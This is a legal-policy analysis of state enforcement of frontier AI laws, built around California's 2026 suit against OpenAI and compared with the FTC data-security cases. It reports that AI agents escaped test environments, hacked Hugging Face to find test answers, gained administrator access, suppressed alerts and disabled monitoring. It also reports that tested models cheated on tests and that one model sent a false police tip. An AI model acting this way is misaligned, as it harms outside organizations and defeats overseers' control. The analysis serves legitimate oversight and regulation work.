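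SB 813 changed substantially during the summer. In July it covered a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission and "artificial intelligence safety standards", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The official title of the signed version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), mentions only independent verification organizations. A commission that set safety standards could have given California a benchmark for judging weak frameworks. Verification organizations have fewer outside standards to apply when they check compliance with state law, because on catastrophic risk SB 53 mostly refers them back to the developer's own framework.

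AB 1405 may prove more useful in the long run. As it stood before the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill set minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute (*AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025). SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators but does not require an audit. If California later adopts Illinois's audit requirement, it will already have a list of auditors and some rules for them. A developer could also promise in its framework to use a registered auditor or an SB 813 organization, and would then owe a penalty if it didn't.

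### Who will do the enforcing

The FTC learned of its early data-security cases because banks noticed fraud or a customer complained. But nobody outside a developer is likely to notice that it skipped a test its framework required, so the states will depend heavily on what developers report and what their employees disclose.

Normally every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. California and Illinois also protect employees who report violations. The new protections cover employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents, but other employees can still rely on each state's general whistleblower law. SB 53 originally covered contractors too, but legislators removed them. That could be a loss, since a developer may hire contractors to test its models.

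The three states send incident reports to different agencies, and not always directly to the lawyers who would sue. California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. New York's go to the financial services office, which must consider passing them to the attorney general. Illinois's go to the emergency-management agency and the attorney general at the same time, which seems the simplest arrangement.

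Funding also constrains enforcement. New York and Illinois charge large developers to cover the cost of administering their laws, so the agencies do not have to compete with other programs for all of their funding. Illinois also puts the penalties it collects into a fund connected with the attorney general's office. California's SB 53 has no similar fee and creates no enforcement unit, although it requires the attorney general's staff to publish a yearly summary of employees' reports starting in 2027.

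New York's ASSET unit was created in November 2026, at most two months before RAISE takes effect. California's attorney general sued OpenAI that same month, so the two largest state offices are both getting their first experience of this work. They will have only a few large developers to watch, whereas the FTC has to cover every industry that holds consumer data. But checking whether a company evaluated a model as promised requires staff who can read the test records and recognize a poor test. The attorneys general could share such staff. Citron found that they had shared expertise on privacy, and three of them investigated Illuminate together.

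## California v. OpenAI: the first state suit over AI agents' cyberattacks

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over cyberattacks by its AI agents. An agent is an AI model set up to pursue a task on its own, for instance by writing and running programs. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous agents without adequate safeguards or monitoring and misled the public about how careful it was. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. No court had ruled on the allegations by late November.

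### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws in an environment it meant to keep offline. The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. KQED reported that, according to OpenAI, the models had inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test.

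Hugging Face's investigators traced about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and found that the agents had been active inside its systems for about two and a half days. The agents are known to have opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and Hugging Face reported no effect on its other public models and datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it, according to the Reuters report *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* in Insurance Journal (2026).

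### What California alleges

Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time he sued. His public statements are less precise: he has called the Hugging Face break-in "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office has called them "cyber incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed attacks. Some may have been much less serious than the break-in.

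California describes incidents involving the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, where agents allegedly reached non-public data in June. Agents also allegedly gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. The state claims that OpenAI kept testing increasingly powerful models despite evidence that its security could not reliably contain them, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

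California's most detailed allegation about monitoring concerns a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. Bonta also cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

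California alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it ran these tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

Finally, Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry. He opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the end of the month. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the company sent "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* adds that the state accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

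### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri denied that the company had stonewalled. He said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Both sides could be right about the inquiry, because a company can give several briefings and still hand over few documents. Pusateri also said that since July OpenAI had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards.

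His main complaint, that California has singled out OpenAI, has some factual support. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model tested by Britain's AI Security Institute had tried to cheat on at least some tests. But courts in negligence cases do not excuse a company just because its competitors took the same risk. Likewise, the FTC did not claim that BJ's had worse security than other stores. Bonta had said in September that he was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, so he may have started with the worst known attack.

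The other laboratories' experience could help OpenAI more on the question of what it should have foreseen. They made their disclosures in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so OpenAI could not have learned from them before that attack, although it could have by 20 September.

### Two claims, and no reported SB 53 claim

California's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful", "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices. Its second is public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets the state act against conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It has named OpenAI Foundation and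 OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and left room to add 100 more.

If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $200,000 for each named defendant, or $400,000 in total. That is very little for a company preparing to go public, so the injunction would matter much more to OpenAI than the penalty. If the judge instead counted every Californian who saw a misleading statement, a million of them would make the maximum $2.5 billion per defendant.

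News accounts of the complaint report no claim under SB 53, the frontier AI law that Bonta also enforces. A breach of SB 53 could still count as an "unlawful" practice under the first claim, but none of the accounts says that Bonta has made this argument.

Under SB 53, Bonta could have sought a maximum penalty 400 times as large. The law allows up to $1 million per violation, according to Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025). But SB 53 does not ban careless testing, so Bonta would have to find a commitment in OpenAI's framework and use the company's records to prove that OpenAI broke it. He says he has hardly any of those records.

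The framework's wording could also be an obstacle. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said it had clarified ambiguous language in the framework in its safety report. Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta can argue that the testing was unfair regardless of the framework's wording.

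The first state suit over AI agents' cyberattacks appears to rest on general California law that long predates the state's frontier AI statute. The FTC likewise relied on Section 5 when there was no data-security law. California's frontier AI statute was written for companies like OpenAI, and Bonta may still use it if he obtains better evidence, but it does not cover the conduct he complains of most directly.

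The governor vetoed SB 1047, the 2024 bill that would have required AI developers to take reasonable care, and OpenAI could argue that a judge should not impose that duty through the Unfair Competition Law. Wyndham made a similar argument against the FTC, based on the narrower data-security laws that Congress had passed, and lost.

OpenAI would probably also lose if it argued that SB 53 blocks the unfair-competition claim. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that another statute blocks such a claim only if it bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct, and that failing to ban the conduct is not enough. SB 53 does not permit unsafe testing, and its text preserves other remedies.

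The nuisance claim looks weaker. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, an argument similar to the FTC's unfairness test, which weighs injury against benefits. One difficulty is that the tests had a safety purpose. Developers have to test a model to learn whether it can carry out cyberattacks, and they might run fewer tests if a judge made them too burdensome. California can answer that it objects only to testing without proper containment and oversight.

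The other difficulty is that a break-in at one company does not obviously harm the community, so California has to rely on the wider pattern and on what could happen next. It has mentioned power grids, hospitals, emergency infrastructure and banks, but news accounts of the lawsuit do not report that OpenAI's agents attacked any of them.

### How closely the case matches Wyndham

The Third Circuit's decision in Wyndham does not bind a California judge, but the comparison is useful, partly because some California appeals courts have used the FTC's three-part test to decide what is unfair to consumers. Both cases are about a company that allegedly had weak controls, missed warnings and told the public otherwise.

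| Subject | FTC's allegations against Wyndham | California's allegations against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier incidents | Hackers broke in twice before the third attack | OpenAI missed signs of escapes before July, and another agent escaped in September |
| Missing controls | No firewalls at critical points, default passwords, unencrypted card data | Test environments that agents could escape, and too little monitoring |
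| Warnings | The FTC's guide and its earlier complaints | OpenAI's own warnings about AI cyberattacks |
| Public promises | "Industry standard practices", encryption and firewalls | Strict controls and constant oversight |
| Intruder | Criminals outside the company | The company's own agents |
| Who suffered | The hotels' guests | Outside organizations |

The Third Circuit held earlier break-ins at Wyndham against the company. California would like to do the same to OpenAI, but that argument depends largely on when OpenAI learned of each incident. Bonta's office says OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks since July, so OpenAI may not have known in July about the agents on the Australian websites in June. Failing to notice them may show poor monitoring, but OpenAI could not have learned from incidents it had not yet discovered.

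OpenAI has no such excuse for the 20 September incident, but that incident appears to have done far less harm than the one at Hugging Face. California therefore has its best evidence of notice for what seems to be the least harmful incident. The FTC had much the same problem with Wyndham, because the company's first break-in was by far the largest.

California has a strong argument that OpenAI failed to monitor its agents adequately. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face attack that it had not monitored them in ways its own researchers considered important. The FTC had to use outside guidance to show what Wyndham should have done, but OpenAI's own researchers had identified the gap.

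The allegation about the test environment is harder to judge, because no security update can fix a flaw that nobody has found. OpenAI said its agents discovered a previously unknown vulnerability and used it to reach Hugging Face's servers, and KQED reports that they exploited another unknown flaw to get out of the test. California says the attack was still "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). On this view, OpenAI should have been ready to stop the models when they found an unknown flaw, because it was testing their ability to find flaws.

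Better controls would also burden OpenAI more than a firewall would have burdened Wyndham. After the attack, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, restricted internet access and closer monitoring. It also said in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The FTC could call Wyndham's missing safeguards readily available without arguing further, but California may have to prove that the benefits of better controls justified the delay.

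Bonta points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. These warnings seem better evidence of foresight than a government brochure that Wyndham may never have read. But Bonta needs warnings that a laboratory's own agents could escape during a test, not just that criminals could use AI to attack, for example, hospitals. News reports of the complaint do not say whether he has any such warnings.

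OpenAI can quote people with no reason to protect it to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called the attack unlike anything his company had seen. Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that tests for dangerous capabilities, described it to his staff as the "first true AI safety incident". The Third Circuit did not have to decide whether Wyndham's break-ins were foreseeable, because Wyndham never claimed that they weren't.

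OpenAI's public assurance of constant oversight is easier to test than Eli Lilly's promise of "security measures", because a judge can ask whether anyone was watching the agents. It is less clear whom the assurance misled. Wyndham's guests read a policy about their own card details before handing them over, but people who use ChatGPT to plan a holiday may never have thought about how OpenAI tests unreleased models. California would have a stronger case if it identified customers or partners who chose OpenAI because it seemed careful.

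California does not have to hold OpenAI responsible for what criminals did, as the FTC had to with Wyndham, because OpenAI built the agents, gave them the task and ran them on its own computers. The case is closer to one about a factory that lets a chemical escape, which is probably why Bonta added a nuisance claim, a type of claim the FTC had no equivalent for.

The FTC could say how many of Wyndham's guests were affected and how much the fraud totaled, but news accounts of California's complaint give no such figures. The attacks by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and Wikimedia involved no purchase or contract, so California can easily show that the two organizations could not have avoided the harm by shopping elsewhere. But if the judge uses the FTC's test, California must still connect the attacks on these organizations to substantial injury to consumers.

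The Australian incident may offer the best connection to the FTC's data-security cases, because Bonta's office says agents entered government databases that held sensitive health information. The incident resembles the exposure of a patient file in LabMD's case, and has the same weakness if nobody can show that the information was misused. California could also use Ramirez's argument from that case that a small chance of very serious harm is enough, though the Eleventh Circuit doubted it.

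### Testing the requested orders against LabMD

California wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its agents and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). A judge who grants this will have to put it into words. Here is one way to write the part about monitoring:

> OpenAI shall monitor its AI agents in a manner reasonably designed to detect and prevent unauthorized activity.

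And here is another:

> Whenever OpenAI trains or tests an agent that can run programs, it shall record every outside connection the agent makes, on a system the agent has no permission to change. If the agent connects to an address not on a list OpenAI approved in writing before the run, OpenAI shall stop the run within five minutes.

If the events of 20 September happened again under the first clause, OpenAI's expert might testify that spotting the agent within minutes and sending the matter to human reviewers was reasonable. An equally qualified expert for the state might testify that a reasonable system would have stopped the run automatically. The Eleventh Circuit posed the same hypothetical about LabMD, with an unspecified "measure x" in place of the automatic stop. On that court's reasoning, the state could not prove a violation, because the clause doesn't mention stopping a run.

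Under the second clause, the judge needs to know when the agent contacted the chatbot and when the run ended. These times are about two hours apart and the limit is five minutes, so OpenAI has violated the order, whether or not two hours was reasonable.

The second clause would not require OpenAI to stop an agent that misused a website on the approved list. An agent that gained administrator-level access, as some allegedly did at OpenAI, might alter the records even without permission. Five minutes may also be the wrong limit, and the judge would need evidence about how often false alarms would halt useful work. The judge could address these problems by letting either side ask for changes as the technology develops.

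The Eleventh Circuit's example of a good order, one requiring LabMD to "eliminate the possibility" of employees installing unauthorized programs, would be a poor model here. An order requiring OpenAI to eliminate the possibility of agents reaching the internet would be just as clear, but OpenAI might be unable to obey it while its agents keep finding unknown flaws. It would then owe penalties for an escape that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. An order specifying how quickly OpenAI must respond is fairer and just as easy to check.

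LabMD does not bind a California court, which may be more tolerant of general wording. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a public nuisance case, the California Supreme Court upheld an injunction that barred members of a street gang from "annoying" or "harassing" people who had complained about them, rejecting the members' objection that such words were too vague. However, most people know when they are harassing a neighbour, while engineers have much less shared experience of what counts as reasonable monitoring of AI agents.

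The penalties are also smaller than those that worried the Eleventh Circuit. A company that intentionally violates an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law can owe up to $6,000 per violation, with each day counting separately. A year-long violation would cost about $2.2 million, compared with $15.1 million at LabMD's rate. Because the violation must be intentional, a company that misread a vague clause in good faith would have a defence, so a California judge has less reason to worry about punishing an honest mistake. But the state would still have to prove the violation, which the first clause would make difficult.

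OpenAI may well settle, as most companies in the FTC's data-security cases did, and it would then have a say in the order's wording. It might prefer a general duty that leaves its engineers free to choose how to comply, and the state might accept one so that it can announce a result. California's settlement with Illuminate contains both a general duty and specific requirements, but only the general duty is permanent.

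A settlement could also leave the public knowing less. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed, thinks the lawsuit might produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, when each side must give the other its evidence. Discovery could show when OpenAI learned of each of the 80 incidents, which California needs to know for its argument about earlier warnings. Myrow notes that this fuller account depends on the case not settling before trial.

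### Other states

Before California sued, a coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 demanding transparency about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). The states also told the company to preserve its records, which could matter a great deal later because the evidence consists largely of computer logs that OpenAI controls.

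Alabama, a member of the coalition, went further on 24 August, when its Attorney General announced a subpoena and accused OpenAI of running an experimental model "without reasonable controls or oversight" (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). The subpoena cites a section of the state's deceptive trade practices act as its legal authority (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Alabama is therefore using consumer law, and the word "reasonable", much as the FTC did. A subpoena only demands evidence, and Alabama could still decide not to sue.

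By 27 November a few states had filed or were considering actions over AI agents that broke into other organizations' websites, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). These states too have generally relied on broad consumer-protection laws. In September New York's attorney general urged people who work in AI to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity, and Bonta has asked for information about OpenAI. Both offices need insiders because a company's own staff are most likely to know about an escape that no victim has noticed.

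Thirteen new state attorneys general, some of whom campaigned on AI safety, take office in January 2027. The FTC has opened its own inquiry into the AI industry. At least eight states have also sued OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT users. Florida's suit, like California's, combines consumer law and public nuisance claims.

In a September letter, Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI developers immediately, according to the California Department of Justice's announcement *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI could quote the letter as an admission that existing law does not cover the problem, but the argument would be weak, since an official can think that a law applies and still want a better one. In the same announcement, Bonta said that developers already have a legal responsibility to make sure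 their models do not carry out cyberattacks, during testing or afterwards.

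## What carries over to frontier AI, and what does not

The FTC's data-security cases support five predictions about how states will enforce safety duties against frontier developers. As of early December 2026, the evidence for these predictions came mostly from complaints and subpoenas, so it consisted largely of unproven allegations.

### Misleading statements first

An attorney general who accuses a developer of misleading the public can start with the statements on the developer's website and does not have to establish in court how safe an AI model should be. The FTC began its data-security work with a case over Eli Lilly's broken promise, and the first AI cases should also rely heavily on what companies said.

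On 14 October 2026 eight states, including Iowa, Arizona and Montana, filed separate suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT. They allege that the company promoted the chatbot as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing its risks, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Field (2026) reports in *Eight States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Risks* that the states say OpenAI did this knowingly. California's suit over the cyberattacks also includes a claim about deceptive safety promises.

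But these states have not relied on deception alone. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the eight also accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, and California objects to the testing itself. The FTC took about three years to move from its case against Lilly, which had made a security promise, to its case against BJ's, which had not, whereas the states have pleaded both kinds of claim from the start. It is therefore safer to predict only that states will find their deception claims the easiest to win or settle.

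The frontier AI laws make such claims easier to find, because in nearly every case about careless testing the attorney general can compare what the company did with a published framework.

### Flagrant and repeated failures

An office with few lawyers who understand AI will probably avoid borderline cases and prefer one against a developer that ignored several warnings, because the earlier incidents help prove that the company knew about the problem. The Third Circuit reasoned this way about Wyndham's repeated break-ins. California's choice of OpenAI fits the pattern, since the company acknowledged more than 80 losses of control. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the complaint's allegation that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

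An attorney general looking for publicity would have chosen the same case, because the worst failures also get the most coverage. Anthropic may provide a better test. Its models tried to get into government websites in October, and one sent a false homicide tip to the police in Philadelphia, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The false tip is likely to attract coverage, but it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic ignored earlier warnings. If a state sued over the tip alone and took no action against a developer with a long record of escapes, publicity would be the better explanation.

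### Where the details will come from

To show what Wyndham should have done, the FTC could point to a guide containing ordinary security advice. An attorney general suing a frontier developer is likely to use technical standards, the developer's own framework and its rivals' practices.

The standards are the weakest of these sources for now. The best known in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It groups its advice under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how organizations should manage their AI systems. Either could help a state show that a developer had no process for assessing risk, but neither sets a deadline for stopping an agent that has escaped from a test. Wyndham's auditor, by contrast, could check the company's systems against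 the card industry's detailed requirements.

These standards will still come up in cases. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires a framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. If a developer says it follows NIST's framework, the attorney general can check whether it does. Texas's 2025 AI law goes a little further by giving a defence to a company that substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI and discovers its own violation through internal review.

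Rivals' practices may be more useful because they can be specific. Suppose four of the five largest developers stop a test automatically when an agent contacts an unapproved address, and the fifth waits for a human to review the alert. An expert for the state can testify that the automatic stop works and that companies can afford it. The fifth developer would have to explain why its tests were different.

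A developer gets less protection from showing that its rivals were equally careless. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that their crews could have avoided with working radios. Most tugboat owners had not supplied radios, but the federal appeals court in New York still held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may lag in adopting a sensible precaution. The decision is about negligence at sea and does not govern California's suit, but it suggests how a judge might answer OpenAI's complaint that every major laboratory has the same problem.

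### Settlements and arguments over wording

Most FTC data-security cases settled, and the AI cases probably will too. OpenAI faces dozens of private lawsuits as well as the states' suits, according to Geo News, and if it lost at trial, private plaintiffs could use the finding against it. BJ's had a similar reason to settle without admitting anything, because banks were seeking millions from it. Wealthy companies have this incentive too. Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the eight states sued OpenAI, according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

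Elections could also affect the timing. Democrats won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Iowa and Kansas are among the eight states suing OpenAI, so their new attorneys general will inherit those lawsuits and may want to settle on different terms.

If the cases do not settle, the defendants will probably contest the wording of the orders, as LabMD did. OpenAI would have an obvious provision to contest, because the eight states want to restrict its development of models capable of improving themselves unless it can ensure that those models are "aligned with human values", in Geo News' paraphrase. Equally qualified experts could disagree about whether a model meets that condition, or about whose values to use. That condition is even harder to apply than the requirement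 for a "reasonably designed" security program that the Eleventh Circuit refused to enforce. A court could more easily enforce an order that barred any model from changing its own training code without a named employee's written approval.

The table shows what would count against each of the five predictions.

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Misstatement claims lead | States lose their deception claims but win on careless testing |
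| States pursue flagrant and repeated failures first | States sue over isolated lapses and ignore developers with repeated escapes |
| Details come from frameworks, rivals and standards | Courts require safeguards that no developer uses and no standard mentions |
| Most cases settle | Courts decide most of the cases that states filed in 2026 |
| Defendants contest the wording of orders | A developer loses at trial, is told to act "reasonably", and appeals only on other grounds |

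### Fair notice under the AI laws

In *Wyndham*, the Third Circuit required little notice because it was interpreting the statute itself, without deferring to the FTC. A California judge would probably interpret SB 53 the same way. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Yamaha Corp. v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), the state's courts decide for themselves what a statute means and give an agency's view as much weight as the circumstances justify. On the Third Circuit's reasoning, a developer would have fair notice if it could reasonably foresee that a court could apply the law to its conduct.

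A developer would have more room to dispute the reporting duty than a precise promise in its framework. Suppose an agent working on an ordinary coding task hides a log file from its developer and no one is hurt. Under SB 53, the developer must report the deception if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Before July 2026, a developer could have argued that a hidden log file was a curiosity. Since agents broke into Hugging Face, it can more easily foresee that a court might disagree. A careful developer would probably file the report, since it costs much less than a lawsuit.

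The penalties may strengthen a developer's argument that SB 53 gave it too little warning. The Third Circuit noted that courts can require clearer warning from a civil law when its penalties are close to criminal ones, and a developer can owe up to $1 million for its first violation of SB 53. That sum alone probably would not persuade a judge to treat the law as nearly criminal, because the penalty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The argument is stronger if the state counts each day as a separate violation. A developer could then admit to one violation but argue that SB 53 did not warn it that each day would count separately.

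New York's rules could raise the notice standard for a different reason. Courts there usually accept an agency's reading of its own regulation unless it is irrational or unreasonable. The state's new AI office might, for example, require developers to describe outside testing "in sufficient detail" and later decide that this means naming the evaluator. If a judge defers to that reading, a developer that left out the name can argue that it was entitled to know the requirement with ascertainable certainty, the stricter form of notice that Wyndham failed to obtain. The office could avoid the dispute by stating in the rule that developers must name the evaluator.

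The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should help the ban on misleading statements survive a fair-notice challenge. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that a law can be less vague if it punishes only people who know what they are doing. The state laws are somewhat stricter than that, because an honest but unreasonable statement still violates them.

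### What could take the place of the FTC's guidebook

The FTC's 2007 guide helped the agency's case against Wyndham because it recommended specific measures before the first break-in. State officials have given AI developers some warnings, but most are less specific than the guide.

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce their delusions. They asked the companies to test models before release, let independent auditors examine the models, and set up procedures for reporting and responding to harmful outputs. They warned that the companies might be breaking state law and gave them until 16 January 2026 to commit to the changes.

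The attorneys general's letter is good evidence of notice for the suits over ChatGPT. The Third Circuit had to consider whether a company in 2008 would have known to read the FTC's complaints, but the attorneys general sent their letter directly to OpenAI ten months before the eight states sued. The letter would help California much less in a case about cyberattacks, because a developer could have followed every recommendation about chatbots that flatter users and still failed to monitor an agent that was looking for software flaws.

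The AI task force that the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah announced in November 2025 could eventually do more. OpenAI and Microsoft joined it to help develop basic safeguards for developers. If the task force published a recommendation to record agents' outside connections, OpenAI could hardly claim later that it had not been told. But membership also gives the companies a chance to keep the recommendations modest. If the task force listed only safeguards that every member already uses, outside developers would be on notice, but OpenAI and Microsoft would not have to change anything.

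The complaints that states filed in October and November 2026 may become the most detailed warnings available to other developers. They have surely read the allegation that OpenAI let a test run for two hours after an agent escaped, but they do not know whether ten minutes would have been acceptable, because states, like the FTC, rarely explain why they decided not to sue.

### When no one knows the probability

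Because data breaches happen often, the FTC could compare the cost of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent.

Suppose a retailer has a 5 percent chance each year of a breach that would cost $10 million, for an expected loss of $500,000 a year. A control that costs $200,000 a year is worth buying if it prevents at least 40 percent of that loss. The estimate does not have to be very accurate. If the true chance of a breach is only 3 percent, the expected loss is $300,000, and the control is still worth buying if it prevents at least two-thirds of it. A perfect control is worth buying unless the chance is below 2 percent.

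Suppose an AI developer's model might cause $1 billion in harm. One expert puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 a year, which gives an expected loss of $100,000. Another puts it at 1 in 1,000,000, which gives an expected loss of $1,000. On the higher estimate, a $50,000 control is worth its cost if it prevents more than half of the risk. On the lower estimate, it costs fifty times the most it could save.

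A judge could not settle this disagreement by waiting. The chance that nothing will happen in the next ten years is 99.9 percent if the first expert is right and 99.999 percent if the second is right, so ten years without an incident would fit both estimates almost equally well. For ordinary breaches, a judge could probably identify a bad estimate from a few years of records from similar retailers.

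The likelihood of harm is harder to estimate for frontier AI than it was in LabMD. The one-in-a-million figure from the FTC's expert in that case was only an illustration, but the agency knew roughly how many people were on the network. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, experts have neither a reliable probability nor a good count of the people who would try.

Near misses can narrow experts' disagreement about expected losses. Suppose a developer's agents escape from tests 80 times in a year. If each escape has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 billion in harm, the expected loss is $800,000 a year. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, it is $8,000. Experts who hold these two estimates still differ by a factor of a hundred, but they don't have to guess how often agents escape, and they can measure whether a new control reduces escapes. This makes test containment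 a better subject for a reasonableness standard than biological weapons, where there may be no comparable series of near misses.

Smaller harms can justify the same controls without any estimate of catastrophe. If an ordinary escape costs outside organizations $20,000 in investigation and repairs, 80 escapes a year cost them $1.6 million. A state would do better to start with costs like these, as the FTC did with card fraud, than to ask a judge to estimate the probability of an attack on the power grid.

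### A small industry with good lawyers

The FTC built its standard from cases in almost every part of the economy. The 47 cases in the Atlantic Council's study involved companies as different as hotels, camera makers and an alcohol-delivery service. Only a handful of developers have both the computing power and the revenue to fall under the main duties of the frontier AI laws. If states settled one case with each of them, there would be far fewer complaints to compare, and one company's peculiarities could easily be mistaken for general requirements.

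Because the frontier AI industry is small, states need fewer cases to put developers on notice. Every large AI developer will study California's complaint against OpenAI, whereas a florist in 2005 had little reason to know about the BJ's settlement. Fewer cases may, however, establish less about what counts as reasonable.

Developers can also afford to keep litigating. LabMD had almost no assets left when it won its appeal, whereas OpenAI can pay for experts and years of appeals. OpenAI also does not have to defend itself first before the agency accusing it, because California took its claims straight to a judge. Both differences make a court ruling more likely than it was in the FTC's cases, although OpenAI still has reasons to settle.

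Private groups may obtain rulings even if the states settle. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). The plaintiffs, which include Public Citizen, want to stop the development of systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks, a much larger request than California's demand for monitoring and secure test environments. A judge could dismiss the case for reasons unrelated to whether the developers were careful. If it proceeds, the five companies would have less control over its outcome than over a settlement with one attorney general.

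### Should courts use the data-security model at all?

Woodrow Hartzog, who with Daniel Solove defended the FTC's data-security settlements, argued for a similar approach to robots in *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (2015). He thought the FTC was the best agency to protect people who buy and use robots. It had experience with companies' promises, internal procedures and product design, and it generally deferred to industry standards and avoided sudden changes in policy. Such a regulator could let a new industry grow while dealing with the worst conduct.

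His argument works well for a household robot whose maker exaggerates its safety, but less well for a model that attacks a company its developer has never dealt with. Deferring to industry standards is also less attractive while the industry is still working out what they should be.

The law professor Gabriel Weil doubts that a duty of reasonable care is enough. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he points out that someone suing for negligence must usually identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. If no known precaution would have made the model safe, a developer could cause enormous harm without being negligent. Weil would make developers liable for some harms regardless of how careful they were. He would also allow punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse, to give companies a reason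 to guard against catastrophes too large for them to pay for.

Weil's objection is strongest when the question is whether a company should have trained or released a model at all. But in California's main complaint, the state's lawyers can name precautions, such as stopping a test automatically, and ask why OpenAI did not take them. An engineer can answer that question in roughly the way a security expert could explain why Wyndham needed a firewall.

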